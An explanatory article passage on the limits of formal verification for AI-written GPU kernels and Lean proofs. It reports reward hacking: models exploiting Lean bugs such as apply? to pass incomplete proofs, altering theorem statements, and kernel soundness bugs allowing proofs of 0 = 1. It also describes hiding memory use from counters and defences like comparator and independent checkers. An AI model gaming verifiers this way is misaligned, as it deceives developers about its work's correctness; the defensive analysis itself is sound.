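Unstated input ranges can make a hack legitimate in the same way. Two programs are equivalent if they agree on every *valid* input, and someone has to decide which inputs are valid. If a developer copies the range from KernelBench's test generator, the valid inputs for ReLU lie between 0 and 1, and returning the input unchanged is provably correct. If the developer allows every bit pattern instead, the checker would reject fast kernels over infinities and "not a number" values that some users never encounter. The range should reflect how people will use the program, which the reference program's author is best placed to know.

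### Properties the specification leaves out

A kernel can be correct and fast but still be a poor replacement because it uses too much memory. One that runs twice as fast but uses three times the memory may crash in a real system where other programs need the same GPU. Zhang and colleagues found that 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels had higher peak GPU memory use than PyTorch. GPT-5.5's kernels saved memory on 82% of the single operations but on only 36% of the full models.

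Using more memory to gain speed is often reasonable, so it isn't hacking in itself. But a reward that ignores memory gives the model no reason to limit how much it uses. A developer could set a memory limit for each task and withhold the reward above it, but measuring memory raises the same problem as measuring time. Zhang and colleagues read PyTorch's own counter, which doesn't include memory that a kernel requests directly from the GPU's driver, so a model trained against that counter could learn to request memory this way.

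Some verified kernels also overwrite their inputs. Martínez and Sorensen's Kuiper kernel for mean squared error takes a list of predictions and a list of targets. Its published specification guarantees that the result approximates the right value and that the targets stay intact, but explicitly allows the kernel to overwrite the predictions. That saves space and is harmless if nothing needs the predictions afterwards. In a larger program that does need them, replacing PyTorch's operation with this kernel would cause a bug, even though the proof is valid. Martínez and Sorensen note that KernelBench's tests don't guard against changed inputs either.

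The running time of cryptographic code must also not depend on the secret key, because an attacker may be able to work out the key by measuring how long the code takes. Two encryption functions can therefore return the same output for every input even though only one is safe to use.

### Errors in the trusted base

A proof can also be wrong because a tool it depends on is wrong. According to Martínez and Sorensen, a proof about a Kuiper kernel depends on the verifier, its SMT solver, the software that translates the program into CUDA, Nvidia's compiler and the model of the hardware. They add that solvers, translators and proof checkers have all had soundness bugs. Alive2 has also accepted incorrect rewrites, some because of its assumptions about function calls.

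Anyone can confirm a solver's counterexample by running both programs on it, but running them can't confirm that no counterexample exists. To make that answer easier to trust, the solver can output a *proof certificate*, a written-out proof that a simpler program can check, as in Pnueli and colleagues' original proposal.

For the example of doubling and halving an 8-bit number without overflow, the solver had to show that two bits can't be both equal and different. Written as simple alternatives, the formula requires all of these to be true:

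$$(\neg b_7 \vee b_6),\quad (b_7 \vee \neg b_6),\quad (b_7 \vee b_6),\quad (\neg b_7 \vee \neg b_6)$$

The first and third imply that b₆ is 1, whatever the value of b₇, while the second and fourth imply that b₆ is 0. A certificate records these steps, and a checker needs only one rule to confirm them. Certificates for real programs can have millions of steps, but each step is still simple. Certificates protect against errors in the solver's search, but not against errors in the software that turned the programs into formulas, because the certificate would then be a correct proof of the wrong formula.

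Code that a proof doesn't cover can also fail. *Who watches the watchers* (2026) describes an automated search for crashes in lean-zip, a compression library written and proved correct in Lean. A 156-byte ZIP file that gave a false size for its contents made Lean's runtime reserve 23 bytes of memory and then try to read an enormous amount of data into them. The library's proofs didn't cover the runtime, which is written in C. The search also found a way to crash the library's archive reader, which had no proof either.

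### How models have fooled Lean

Errors in Lean matter because Trivet and several GPU projects use it to check proofs that a language model has written. The best-documented exploit comes from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces at least three of the model's published proofs to a bug in `apply?`, a command that searches for a lemma to finish a proof. Before version 4.20.0, Lean could report success when the search had failed, without the usual warning that a step was missing.

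*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) shows another attempt by the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, on a problem from a 1997 mathematics competition. The proof looks like a normal induction, but its inductive step tries a series of commands that fail and ends with `apply?`. The file still compiled, but a check of the proof's axioms, like the one Trivet makes, exposed the gap.

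A model can also try to change the theorem it is supposed to prove. To guard against this when evaluating its theorem-proving model, the Chinese company Meituan accepted a proof only if Lean verified it and the theorem still matched the original (*LongCat-Flash-Prover*, 2026).

The `apply?` exploits avoided Lean's core program, the proof kernel, but more recent exploits made the kernel itself accept invalid proofs. Lean's release notes (2026) for July 22 describe an error, found by Patrick Hulin with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, that could make the kernel accept any theorem. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, that he had produced with AI assistance. Lean accepted the proof, which used no extra axioms. According to *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), the same error allows a proof that 0 = 1.

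Both errors require *metaprogramming*, in which a file runs its own code inside Lean while Lean processes it. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, described an error outside the core, in a function that cuts up text. The error let Lean display a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. The company found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

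An error like this is worse for training than a gap in the tests because a model could exploit it on every task, whereas the ReLU shortcut works on only one. Every statement follows from a contradiction such as 0 = 1, so a model that can prove a contradiction could "prove" that a program returning zero is equivalent to any reference program and earn the maximum reward each time.

A harness can make such exploits much harder to reach by forbidding metaprogramming, which optimization proofs don't need. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also advise against `native_decide`, a command that lets Lean run compiled code and accept the result. It is convenient for checking a rewrite on all 65,536 values of a 16-bit number, but it adds Lean's whole compiler to the trusted base, and compiler bugs have produced proofs of false statements. With Alive2 or Volta, the model doesn't submit a proof, so it can influence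 the checker only through the candidate program.

### A second checker

Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for checking proofs from untrusted sources. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, comparator allows only listed axioms and can run additional proof checkers alongside Lean's core. It processes the submitted file in a sandbox, which limits what the file's code can access, and compares the exported theorem with the one requested. Comparator wasn't vulnerable to the error that Hulin found, but a proof could exploit the Collatz error even through comparator, according to Lean's notes on that error (2026).

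Kumar's disproof also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explains how in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026). Lean's core failed to check one part of a definition. Nanoda did check that part, but an unrelated bug made it accept certain expressions of the wrong type, and the disproof had such an expression there. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug a week earlier, so the current version would have rejected the disproof.

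Two checkers still offer real protection if they are actually independent, because the same false proof has to get past both. But a third checker, lean4lean, has the same error as Lean's core because its developers copied the design of that part. An outdated second checker may also offer little protection, since anyone can read about the bugs it still has. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

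### Would training find such errors?

Martínez and Sorensen argue that a trusted base is safer than a test suite because it is fixed and shared. Repairing the checker once helps with every kernel it checks, while each new task needs its own tests and tolerances. The Collatz episode partly supports them, since de Moura's team had a fix ready one hour after the report. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) had predicted that a hardened checker would end most such trouble unless someone found "a true bug in the actual kernel", which happened fourteen months later.

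In a comment that Brossard quotes, de Moura says he expects more of these cases because AI systems are good at exploiting bugs in proof checkers. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) claims more generally that no fixed reward stays effective as the model improves, so developers have to keep improving the verifier along with it. Its evidence comes from tests and language-model judges, which are much easier to fool than a proof checker.

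In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two practitioners, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-written proof will, within a year, pass comparator and survive at least 48 hours of scrutiny by experienced Lean programmers. Max expects that one will. He reasons that training consistently produces models that cheat, and that Lean is an obvious place to train them. Thomas agrees that models will find more bugs but doubts that they can hide them. An exported proof contains no executable code, so experts can examine it safely with many tools. For instance, Lean immediately reports an error when someone writes the malformed definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code.

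Thomas's argument is persuasive for a famous theorem, which attracts experts. But a training run can produce thousands of proofs that one matrix multiplication equals another, and nobody reads them all, so a false proof only has to pass the software's check. However, the people who reported the errors in Lean's core were looking for them or demonstrating them, and no published case describes a model that found one while being trained to write faster code. Max adds that it is unclear whether OpenAI deliberately searched for all the soundness bugs it reported to Lean's developers or discovered some through reward hacking.

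Saved proofs let developers recover from a flaw in the checker in a way that a test suite doesn't. After repairing the checker, they can recheck every proof that earned a reward and find the first training step that rewarded a false one. The model will still have learned from the exploit, so they would then have to restart from a copy of the model saved before that step.
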